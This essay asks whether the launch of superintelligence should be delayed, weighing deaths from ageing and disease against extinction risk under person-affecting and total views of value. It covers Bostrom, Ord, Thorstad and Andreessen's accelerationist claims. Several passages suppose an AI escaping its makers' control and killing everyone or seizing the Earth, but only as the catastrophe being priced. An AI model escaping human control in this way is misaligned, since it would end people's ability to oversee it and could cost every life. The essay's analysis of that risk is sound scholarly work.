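# Should superintelligence be delayed? Counting people alive now against counting everyone who could live

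## The choice and the two ways of counting

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It could speed up medicine enough to cure most diseases and perhaps halt ageing, but it could also kill everyone if it escaped its makers' control. People who expect superintelligence to arrive therefore argue about when it should. If each further year of safety research lowers the chance of disaster, waiting reduces the risk, but people go on dying of heart disease, cancer and old age in the meantime.

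In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the toll of ordinary mortality at 170,000 deaths a day. He compares the decision whether to delay superintelligence to that of a patient with severe coronary disease who is considering bypass surgery. The surgery may kill the patient, but without it a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the patient may not live that long. Bostrom offers this comparison in place of an older one, Russian roulette, in which the player can put the gun down and walk away unharmed.

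The comparison to a heart patient facing surgery closely fits people alive now, because they will all die without some great advance in medicine. It doesn't fit humanity as a whole, because newborns replace the dead and, unless some other disaster strikes, humanity could go on for a very long time even if nobody ever lived past 120. One way of counting adds up what happens to the people alive now, and the other adds up every life there will ever be.

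### The terms of the calculation

Bostrom declines to define superintelligence exactly, and he often writes AGI (artificial general intelligence) when discussing the same decision. A system that outdid the best oncologists, chip designers and diplomats at their own work would be superintelligent, but a chess program that beats every human is not, because it does only one thing.

The *launch* is when superintelligence goes into use at scale, simplified to a single date. If the launch is on 1 January 2040, everyone starts to face the risk and benefit from the cures that day. Bostrom grants that the real process may be gradual and spread over many systems, but he expects the same trade-off to apply.

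A *catastrophe* is a launch that kills everyone, and p is its probability. One reader objected in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that this definition omits outcomes worse than death, such as an AI that stays loyal to a few powerful people while everyone else lives in inescapable servitude. If waiting also makes those outcomes less likely, a calculation that leaves them out undervalues waiting.

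*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of living 100 more years and a 10% chance of dying immediately have an expected value of 90 years.

In these arguments, *life expectancy* means the average number of years people have left. If half of a group will live 30 more years and the other half 50, the group's life expectancy is 40. Bostrom uses 40 for people alive now. He gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73.

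The *mortality hazard* is a person's yearly chance of dying. If it stays constant at m, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−mt), and life expectancy is 1/m. A life expectancy of forty years therefore corresponds to a hazard before launch, m0, of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Bostrom sets the hazard after a successful launch, m1, at roughly the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone whose hazard stayed at that level would live 1,400 years on average.

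The constant hazard is a simplification that makes the first years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they are. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's roughly eight billion people would die in the first year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right, but most people now alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, and the model brings many of their deaths forward.

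A *quality-adjusted life-year* (QALY) is a year of life weighted by how good it is, with a weight of 1 for full health. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 equal seven QALYs. Using QALYs lets a calculation include both the years a launch might add to people's lives and any improvement in the quality of those lives.

### The infertility case

If everyone became infertile tomorrow but everyone now alive still lived a full, happy life, the last person would die about a century later and human history would be over. Parfit (2017) opens *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* with a variant in which everyone chooses to have no children in exchange for living a thousand years. He asks whether that would be bad.

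On an *impersonal view*, one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for no particular person. The main example is the *total view*, on which the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it and whenever they live. On this view, the infertility case is close to the worst thing that could happen. In a modest example, humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time, all living good lives. That makes 8,000 trillion years of life. The people alive today, with 40 years left each, account for 320 billion of those years, or one part in 25,000. Universal infertility would leave those years unaffected but prevent all the others. Even if people alive today had Parfit's thousand-year lives, the part that remains would be only one in a thousand.

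On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) describes the view as holding that the case for or against an act depends entirely on the reasons for or against it from the standpoint of particular individuals. *The Nonidentity Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Parfit's statement of the intuition, "what is bad must be bad for someone", and Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In the simplest version, only people alive now count. A child who is never conceived is not worse off for it, so the only losses that count are those of the living, such as the children they hoped to raise, the work they meant to hand on, and the company and care of younger people in old age. Since the case stipulates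 that the living still have happy lives, that loss may be small.

Many people recoil from this verdict. In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no birth has been recorded for more than 25 years. He argues that the coming end of human life would horrify us even if nobody we love died early because of it. That reaction fits the total view well, but a defender of the person-affecting view can reply that the people who feel this horror are alive now and have hopes for what happens after they die, so it counts as a loss to them.

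Surveys show that many people do not share the total view's verdict. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026) reports that 68.6% of American participants in one study thought human extinction within 100 years would be bad, while 24.9% thought it neither good nor bad. In China the shares were 69.9% and 21.0%. The majority's answer does not show that they regret the loss of people who would never be born, because a question about extinction in general also covers early deaths. The infertility case separates the two.

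### Why the two views disagree about waiting

If a launch killed everyone, eight billion people would each lose 40 years of life and their chance of living far longer. On the person-affecting view, that loss alone would make it the worst disaster in history. The total view also counts the loss of all later generations. Either view would therefore justify some delay to make a catastrophe less likely.

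They differ over how much. Suppose p is 10% today and would be 9% after a year of further safety work, and assume generously that a successful launch saves everyone who is still alive. On the simplest person-affecting view, launching now leaves 90% of eight billion people, or 7.20 billion in expectation, to benefit from the new medicine. If the launch waits a year, 62 million people die in the meantime and the launch leaves 91% of the remaining 7.94 billion, or 7.22 billion, so waiting is slightly better. With Bostrom's constant hazard of 2.5%, 200 million die during the year and the launch leaves 91% of 7.8 billion, or 7.10 billion, so launching now is better. A delay prevents and permits similar numbers of deaths, so the answer depends on the inputs.

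On the total view, the benefit of waiting far outweighs the loss. In the illustration's million-year future, a one-year delay that lowers the risk by one percentage point saves the equivalent of about 10,000 years of human history. The ratio grows with longer futures. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, uses the lifespan of galaxies and estimates that a one-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

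Much of the gap comes from how the two views treat births. The simplest person-affecting view counts only people alive now, and almost all of them would die during a century's delay. Even a perfectly safe launch would then be worth almost nothing on this view. On the total view, people born during the delay replace those who die, so a launch in a century would be worth as much to humanity as one today.

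The two views also differ on disasters that leave survivors. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On a simple count of living people, a launch certain to kill one person in ten is then as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. On the total view, the one-in-ten chance that everyone dies is vastly worse, because if nine tenths of humanity survived, they could rebuild and humanity could still have its future. Ordinary opinion is closer to the person-affecting count here. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents agreed that humanity should prevent its extinction but did not judge extinction uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. This result is not firm, because more of them judged extinction uniquely bad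 when the researchers asked about an animal species instead of humans.

### Bostrom's two papers

Bostrom made both calculations, 23 years apart. *Astronomical Waste* sets out the impersonal case and concludes that, on the total view, safety should take priority over speed almost without limit. In its last section, he concedes that someone who counts only existing people would have to weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper weighs these risks and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the benefit of people alive now.

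Bostrom does not present this as his overall verdict. In a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to add the impersonal analysis but set it aside because the text was growing too long. He adds that the best date, all things considered, depends on important factors that the paper does not cover. In reply to a critic on LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or the one he would endorse on balance. He thinks it may be one component of a more complex ethics, or a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each ethical theory that a person takes seriously has seats. He also writes in the paper's conclusion that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

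Some readers have still taken it as advocacy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it an argument for accelerationism, the position that AI development should go faster, which he finds abhorrent. Bostrom's wording gives this reading some support. In his conclusion, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if one counts living people alone. He also calls it "clear" in the working paper, though "plausible" in the forum version, that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. His explicit statements about scope are still the better guide, and they limit the results to the case where only people who already exist count.

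The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised an objection that applies even under that condition. Living people want things that a sum of QALYs leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom agreed, but answered that his paper does discuss concern for one's children, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs with the impersonal analysis he had put off. The second part of his answer is doubtful, because people now alive hold that wish, just as they hold the hopes that would be disappointed in the infertility case. A person-affecting view can therefore count it without giving any weight to the unborn, and counting it would favour longer waits.

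Bostrom also restricts the 2026 paper to "mundane" considerations, which most educated people today would not find outlandish once they accept that the technology is possible. He leaves out "arcane" ones, which include arguments that we may be living in a computer simulation, digital minds (software with a moral claim of its own), aliens, theology and the ethics of infinite quantities. He regards these as relevant and important but harder to handle. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) explores one of them, the idea that there may be a wider community of powerful beings whose norms a new superintelligence ought to respect.

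The restriction keeps the arithmetic finite. Bostrom notes that once arcane possibilities are included, a living person's expected lifespan may be infinite with or without a launch, and comparing 40 years with 1,400 no longer settles the choice. The restriction affects the impersonal case less than one might expect. The largest population estimates in *Astronomical Waste* assume simulated minds, but Bostrom also gives a far smaller estimate for biological humans spread among the stars. Even on that estimate, delaying settlement by one second forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives.

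## Why the total view accepts long delays

Bostrom arrives at ten trillion lives a second by counting stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 of them. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. If each person lived a hundred years, 10^23 potential lives would be lost for every century the supercluster stayed empty. A century has about three billion seconds, so about 30 trillion lives would be lost per second of delay, which Bostrom cautiously puts at "over 10^13".

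His larger estimate assumes that human minds run as software instead of in biological bodies. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10^17. Each such computer could then run 10^25 minds, which raises the estimated loss to about 10^29 lives for each second of delay. Bostrom also mentions a calculation based on the growth of entropy that gives a far higher figure, but he does not rely on it because no known technology could use all that wasted energy.

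His argument works for any huge number of future lives. It assumes that those lives would be worth living, that their value adds up no matter how many other happy people there are, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place. The total view accepts all of this, though adding up value this way also leads to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Someone who values friendship, knowledge or art as well as happiness can accept the argument too, as long as they think more of these things is better.

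Bostrom was writing about settling space by any technology. His argument applies to the launch date because superintelligence could make settlement possible, and a later launch would then delay it.

On the total view, a slight change in the chance that humanity ever settles the stars matters more than when it does so. If settling them one second sooner adds ten trillion lives, hardly any charity can do as much good as faster technology. But extinction before settlement would lose the stars permanently, and galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. Bostrom therefore concludes that a utilitarian should minimise existential risk, by which he means the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

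### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose that humanity could enjoy the benefits of a successful launch for T years if it launched today, and that each of those years has the same value, w. If the catastrophe probability today is p0, launching now has an expected value of (1 − p0)wT. If humanity waits d years and the probability falls to p1, the expected value is (1 − p1)w(T − d). The two are equal when

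d = T × (p0 − p1) / (1 − p1).

When the risk is small, the divisor is close to 1, and cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about 0.01 × T. If T is a billion years, that is 10 million years, which is Bostrom's figure. The justified delay is longer when the risk is higher. A cut from 10% to 9% justifies 11 million years, and a cut from 51% to 50% justifies 20 million, because raising the chance of survival from 49% to 50% is a proportionally larger improvement than raising it from 90% to 91%.

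Ten million years is the longest delay worth accepting to lower the risk by one percentage point. A shorter delay that achieves the same reduction is better, just as a buyer willing to pay £500,000 for a house would rather pay £300,000. If one year of safety research is enough, humanity should wait one year, and only a further fall in the risk could justify a second. The best launch date therefore depends on how fast research lowers the risk, and can't be worked out from the ten-million-year figure alone.

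In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord derives the same trade-off in a more general form. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Bringing progress forward shifts the curve left, and delay shifts it right. If the curve has a long plateau, shifting progress by some fraction of humanity's lifespan matters about as much as changing its chance of survival by the same proportion. For a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving the present danger by one part in a million. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

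The total view accepts long delays even if value never plateaus. If people spread through space at a steady speed in every direction, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the last years are four times as valuable as the average year. A delay removes some of those last years, so it loses four times as much value, and a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk justifies a delay of 2.5 million years instead of 10 million. Ord notes that faster progress would be worth more than lower risk only if value had an extreme peak late in history.

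Superintelligence might not only move the curve but also speed up all later progress, in which case going without it would mean losing a share of the entire future. Ord replies to arguments of this type that many such accelerations would have happened eventually anyway, and in those cases an earlier start changes only the date. The same reasoning applies if humanity postpones the launch of superintelligence but eventually carries it out.

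*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies Bostrom's argument directly to AI. To the complaint that humanity loses a new galaxy with each year of delay, it replies that extinction could lose us the cosmos. It recommends slow development until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. The exchange rate sets a stricter standard than this threshold. With a billion years at stake, eliminating a 0.001% launch risk would be worth a delay of up to 10,000 years. Finding this hard to believe is a reason to examine T.

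### Whether the end date moves

The calculation assumes that the future has a fixed end, such as the death of the stars, so every year of delay removes a year of the good period. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord asks what happens if the end can move. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, technology, institutions and morals all one year ahead of schedule. If human history ends when the sun burns out, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final, much higher quality. But if history ends with an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery, faster progress also brings that invention forward, so humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains nothing in return.

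Ord criticizes economists and historians who praise progress for seldom asking what will end human history, although the answer can change whether progress is good or bad. He does not claim that progress is bad, and he sees a way to defend it. Advancing progress is worthwhile on average if the chance that the end date is fixed exceeds the value of a present year divided by the value of a final one. If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, that chance has to exceed 10%.

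With Bostrom's numbers, that threshold is tiny. A settled supercluster would hold about ten trillion times as many people as the Earth does now, so on the total view even a remote chance that the end date is fixed means an expected loss from delay. If that chance were only 10%, the expected loss would be a tenth of Bostrom's estimate, and reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of 100 million years.

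Ord's burst of progress speeds up safety research along with everything else. The delays considered here are meant to postpone the launch while safety research continues, which is an example of what Ord calls differential progress. If all work, including safety research, stopped for ten years, humanity would face the same probability of catastrophe ten years later and would have gained only ten more years at its present level.

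### If the danger never passes

Humanity may not last a billion years even after a successful launch. If something else, such as an engineered plague, has a constant 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, it will survive for another 1,000 years on average. With T at 1,000 years instead of a billion, reducing the risk from the launch by one percentage point justifies a delay of about ten years.

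The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay defending concern for the far future, notes that this rate gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The essay calls the first figure plausible and the second much too low. It also reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of that rate, humanity would last 10,000 years on average, and cutting the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point would justify a century of delay. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should average the expected lifespans of 1,000 and 10,000 years rather than the rates. The average is 5,500 years, which justifies 55 years of delay per percentage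 point.

The philosopher David Thorstad bases a wider objection on persistent risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

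Now suppose that someone eliminated this century's risk entirely but could do nothing about later ones. Humanity would be sure to reach the next century but would face the same risk there. The gain is exactly one century's worth of value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is therefore worth a twentieth of a century, or five years, while taking a point off a 2% risk is worth 50 years. Thorstad concludes, surprisingly, that pessimism weakens the case for preventing extinction, because humanity gains less by surviving a danger now if it faces more dangers later.

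In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, he assumes that centuries become more valuable as humanity expands. If value grows with the square of time, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%. With cubic growth, it is worth about 60 present centuries at the higher risk and about 75 million at the lower. Expansion can therefore make survival astronomically valuable, but only if the risk is low. Such growth raises the stakes of the launch decision but does not lengthen the acceptable delay. If expansion starts at the launch, waiting postpones it, and at a constant yearly risk of 0.1%, each year of waiting still forfeits about 0.1% of the total value.

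Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of the value of preventing extinction often confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all time, leave out background risk and neglect how populations change. The first mistake matters for Bostrom's percentage point, which is worth 10 million years of delay only if it reduces the total chance that humanity ever dies out early. Cutting the launch risk by one point is worth less, because humanity still has to survive the other dangers.

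### The time of perils

Thorstad concedes that the astronomical figures would hold under one assumption, that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. This hypothesis takes its name, the *time of perils*, from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that discover how to destroy themselves and then either learn restraint or perish.

In Thorstad's model, reducing the present risk is worth a great deal only if the danger is brief and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils, and is cut to 18% for the present century. If the perils last two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If they last ten centuries, it is worth 27, and if they last fifty, a tenth of one century. Even when the perils last only two centuries, the cut is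 worth less than two centuries of life if the later risk is 1% per century. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a steep fall in risk and finds them all too weak. One is that nations might grow wiser and learn to act together, so that each considers the safety of everyone and not only of its own citizens. That would multiply the number of people considered by twenty for a country with 5% of the world's people, and by less than seven for China or India, which each have more than 15%. He thinks a pessimist needs far more than that.

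Growing wealth is another reason the risk might fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies gain less from further consumption and spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties danger to consumption, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. He adds that technology can make safety measures dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. Governments also don't spend the amount on safety that is optimal in the model.

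The last is settling other planets, which would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes. But pessimists worry much more about human-made dangers, and Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

He does not examine a fourth reason, which matters most here. In a note, he mentions that AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other threat, but says the question is too large for the paper. His objection therefore does not cover the case in which a successful launch makes humanity safe.

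*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues for that case by distinguishing state risks from transition risks. A *state risk*, such as nuclear war, continues for as long as humanity remains exposed to it. A *transition risk* arises once, during a change. Superintelligence may be a transition risk, because the danger may be over if humanity survives its arrival. The essay gives a 5% to 10% chance that something, whether a benevolent superintelligence, space settlement or an unforeseen development, secures humanity's survival for the long term, and it acknowledges that this estimate is subjective. About 5% is enough for the argument. A 5% chance of a billion safe years adds 50 million years to humanity's expected lifespan, and the 1,000 years from Stern's rate are negligible by comparison. A critic could bring the stakes back down to Thorstad's level only by being extremely confident that danger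 will persist.

### What can go wrong during the wait

Restoring the stakes does not necessarily restore the ten million years. If a successful launch would end a background risk of 0.1% a year and open up a billion safe years, the future is immensely valuable, but each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of losing all of it. Ten years of waiting then costs about 1% of the future, which is what a one-point cut in a small launch risk would gain. The acceptable delay depends on what brings the background risk to an end:

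| Background risk of 0.1% a year | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Continues for ever | About 10 years |
| Ends only with a successful launch | About 10 years |
| Ends after 200 years, whenever the launch happens | About 10 million years |

The risk might end after 200 years even without superintelligence, perhaps because humanity grows wiser or richer. In that case, humanity has to survive those 200 years whether it launches early or late, so waiting loses only the years of benefit that an earlier launch would have brought. If only superintelligence can end the risk, a failed launch would be the worst of losses, but a long wait would also be reckless. The time-of-perils reply therefore supports very long delays only if humanity can become safe without a launch.

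The length of delay the total view accepts also depends on the size of the background risk. From the fossil record and humanity's own survival so far, Ord puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below one in 1,000 per century. If natural disasters were the only danger, cutting the launch risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of at least 1,000 years, even if only a launch could remove that danger. Human-made dangers are probably larger and much harder to estimate. Ord's figure of one in six for an existential catastrophe by 2100 includes AI, so using it as the background risk would count the launch risk twice. Many disasters would also leave survivors. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that a nuclear war might kill most people but not everyone. Such a war would add to the background risk only if humanity never recovered.

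McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is large relative to all the others, and tends to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively small. That is a fair rule of thumb if safety research removes a steady share of the launch risk each year. If that share is 5%, a launch risk of 20% falls by one percentage point in the first year, far more than a background risk of 0.1% a year adds. A launch risk of 1% falls by only 0.05 points, less than the background risk adds, so waiting makes extinction more likely. The sizes of the two risks are not enough to settle the matter, though, because even a large launch risk would give no reason to wait if research could not lower it.

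The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same two dangers and finds that launching at a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, a result that surprised the post's author. So the total view does not necessarily require waiting until a launch is almost perfectly safe. It accepts very long delays when the world is otherwise secure and the risk from a launch keeps falling, but not a permanent delay, which would forfeit the future it was meant to protect.

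### Discounting future welfare

All these calculations give a life the same weight whenever it is lived. Economists often apply a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year until it arrives. At 1% a year, the whole future counts as much as 100 years would without discounting, so reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of at most about one year. The number of stars no longer affects the trade-off, because it multiplies the value of an early launch and a late one equally.

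Even low discount rates greatly shorten the delay worth accepting. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a rate of 0.2% from an analysis of the long-run benefits of research, and one of 1.1% from the longest-run recommendations in the US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of five years at 0.2%, and of eleven months at 1.1%. Bostrom writes that his conclusion could accommodate "some degree" of discounting, which is right if the conclusion is only that safety can be worth a short delay. But a rate of just one millionth of one per cent a year would cut his figure of 10 million years to about one million.

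Whether to discount future benefits depends on the reason. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord accepts that money should often count for less if it comes later, partly because its recipients will probably be richer, but this does not apply to welfare itself. Uncertainty about whether humanity will survive is also a good reason, but the background risk already accounts for it, so a separate discount would count it twice. The remaining reason is a bare preference for benefits that come sooner. Ord rejects this, as most moral philosophers do, and cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others. At 1% a year, such a preference would make one death today as bad as about 150 deaths five centuries from now. Someone with this preference can count every future person and still want the launch almost as soon as someone who cares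 only about the next hundred years.

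## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

The best-known argument against delay is that people will die whom AI could have saved. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He described deaths that an AI could have prevented, had it existed, as "a form of murder". He listed car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. He thought medicine was in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together.

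He doesn't estimate how many lives are at stake or weigh the lives AI might save against those it might end. His claim covers every kind of AI, from self-driving cars to superintelligence. Elsewhere in the manifesto, he writes that he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse. If the probability of catastrophe is zero, nothing offsets the deaths caused by delaying a life-saving technology, and his conclusion follows. If it is above zero, he also needs to show that waiting would not reduce it enough to outweigh those deaths.

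The same argument is common among effective accelerationists, a loose movement whose members call their opponents "decels". In 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, the writer accuses Andreessen of attacking a straw man and expects to be called a decel for it. A writer at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. The second question still applies, but the first is now less persuasive. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would probably slow medical AI too.

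Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive within a few decades. In the LessWrong discussion of his paper, one commenter argued that a pause would probably seriously harm billions of living people by slowing medical progress. The commenter accused the forum of treating this point as taboo, but conceded that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

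The argument has since entered politics. When the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on AI, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, replied that AI development is key to medical breakthroughs. In the same month, August 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. His forecast is only a premise of the argument against delay. Even if he is right, the number of deaths a delay would cause still has to be worked out.

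### Counting the deaths

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion now alive. If launching today were certain to succeed and would end death at once, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths. A 0.76% chance of killing everyone also results in 62 million deaths on average, so by this measure a year's delay is as bad as an extra 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk.

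That figure is a ceiling, because a delay does not cause all the deaths that happen during it. Some people would have died whatever superintelligence could do for them. Others would have died in the catastrophe if the launch had failed. If s is the share of deaths that a successful launch would prevent, and p is the catastrophe probability of a launch today, the number of deaths that a year's delay causes is

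62 million × s × (1 − p).

| Share of deaths a successful launch prevents | Catastrophe probability of a launch today | Deaths caused by a year's delay | Extinction risk that costs as many lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| All | 10% | 56 million | 0.68 points |
| All | 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| One third | 0% | 21 million | 0.25 points |
| One third | 10% | 19 million | 0.23 points |
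| One third | 50% | 10 million | 0.13 points |

Andreessen's claim that "any" deceleration costs lives is wrong even if superintelligence could prevent every death. If a year of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, as in the earlier example, the delay causes 56 million deaths but saves about 81 million lives in expectation. If the research lowered the probability by only half a percentage point, it would save about 41 million lives, fewer than the 56 million lost to the delay. If superintelligence could prevent only a third of deaths, a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point would justify the year's delay.

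The accelerationist argument needs an estimate of how quickly safety research reduces risk. Even if two people agree on how many people die each day, one who thinks a year of research removes a tenth of a large risk should expect a year's delay to save lives, while one who thinks the research achieves almost nothing should expect the delay to cause more deaths.

Some critics object to the exchange rate itself. If humanity accepted an extra 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk to speed up AI by a year, and did so every year for a century, its chance of surviving the century would be only about 47%. This objection is decisive on the total view, because the survivors of a slow century would still have humanity's whole future ahead of them. It is much weaker if only people alive now count. Nearly all of them would die during that century anyway, so a 47% chance of a far longer life could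 look attractive to them.

### Treatments that arrive late

The table assumes that death rates drop on the day of the launch. In practice, researchers would have to find the treatments, doctors would have to test them and factories would have to make them. A long lag between the launch and the treatments would mostly change when the deaths from a delay happen, rather than how many there are.

Suppose a successful launch prevents 10% of deaths in its first year, 20% in its second and so on, until it prevents all of them in the tenth. If the launch comes a year late, the share of deaths prevented is 10 percentage points lower in each of those ten years. About 6 million more people die each year, which adds up to 62 million. The total is the same as if the launch prevented all deaths from the start, but only a tenth of it falls in the year of the delay.

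A year's delay could cause fewer deaths if governments used the time for preparations they would not otherwise have made, such as building hospitals and vaccine factories or recruiting volunteers for trials. If those preparations brought the treatments to patients a year sooner after the launch, the delay would cause no extra deaths. The toll would also be lower if other research found some of the cures during the delay. Bostrom accepts that a major fall in mortality before the launch would make longer waits worthwhile.

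Most medicine postpones death instead of preventing it. A woman who is cured of cancer at 80 may die of heart failure at 90. If a launch postponed a third of deaths by ten years, delaying it by a year would lose about 207 million years of life. Extinction would kill people who have 40 years left on average, a loss of 328 billion years. The delay would therefore be as bad as adding 0.06 percentage points to the risk of extinction, a quarter of the figure in the table.

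Treating a death during the delay as equal to a death in a catastrophe caused by superintelligence is fair only if superintelligence can halt ageing. A woman of 80 would then have centuries ahead of her, just like the young people a catastrophe would kill. The strongest claims about the harm of delay therefore depend on a cure for ageing, and cures for individual diseases would support only much weaker claims.

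### How fast AI could improve medicine

Bostrom imagines that after superintelligence is launched, doctors could regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, kill every tumour cell without side effects and restore clogged arteries to a youthful state. He calls such treatments "realistic and imminent" with superintelligence guiding research, but his calculation assumes they are available from the day of the launch and does not test whether they would arrive.

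According to Häggström, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) centres on the idea of fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade, with the help of what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre.

Even a century of progress would not necessarily prevent every death. If ordinary medical progress lowers the death rate at every age by 1% a year, a hundred years would lower it by 63%. If superintelligence compressed those years into ten, medicine would prevent a third of deaths about four years after the launch and just under two thirds after ten. Someone who accepts Amodei's speed but expects the same kind of progress as before should therefore put the preventable share well below 100% for at least a decade. A higher estimate depends on expecting discoveries unlike those of the past century, such as a treatment that stops ageing.

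Whether research could go ten times as fast depends on the slowest step. If a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, an AI that designed it in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to about eight, a reduction of only a fifth. To make the process ten times as fast, researchers would also have to finish the tests within a year.

Testing treatments is slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. To learn whether a drug slows dementia over five years, doctors have to give it to patients and wait five years. They can't deliberately make healthy people ill, and they have data on a limited number of patients. In chess or programming, a computer can try an idea in seconds and discard it if it fails, so fast progress in those fields is weak evidence about how fast AI can cure cancer.

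The Covid-19 vaccines give an idea of how quickly a vaccine can be developed when everyone is in a hurry. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of those 11 months went on trials and production, though this was still very fast for a vaccine. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus was spreading so quickly that researchers soon saw enough infections to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated.

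Few diseases allow quick trials. Enrolling more volunteers shortens a trial if the illness strikes at random, since twice as many people will have the same number of heart attacks in about half the time. It doesn't help if the drug takes ten years to have an effect. A treatment for ageing is the hardest to test quickly, because the most direct evidence that it works is that people who take it live longer.

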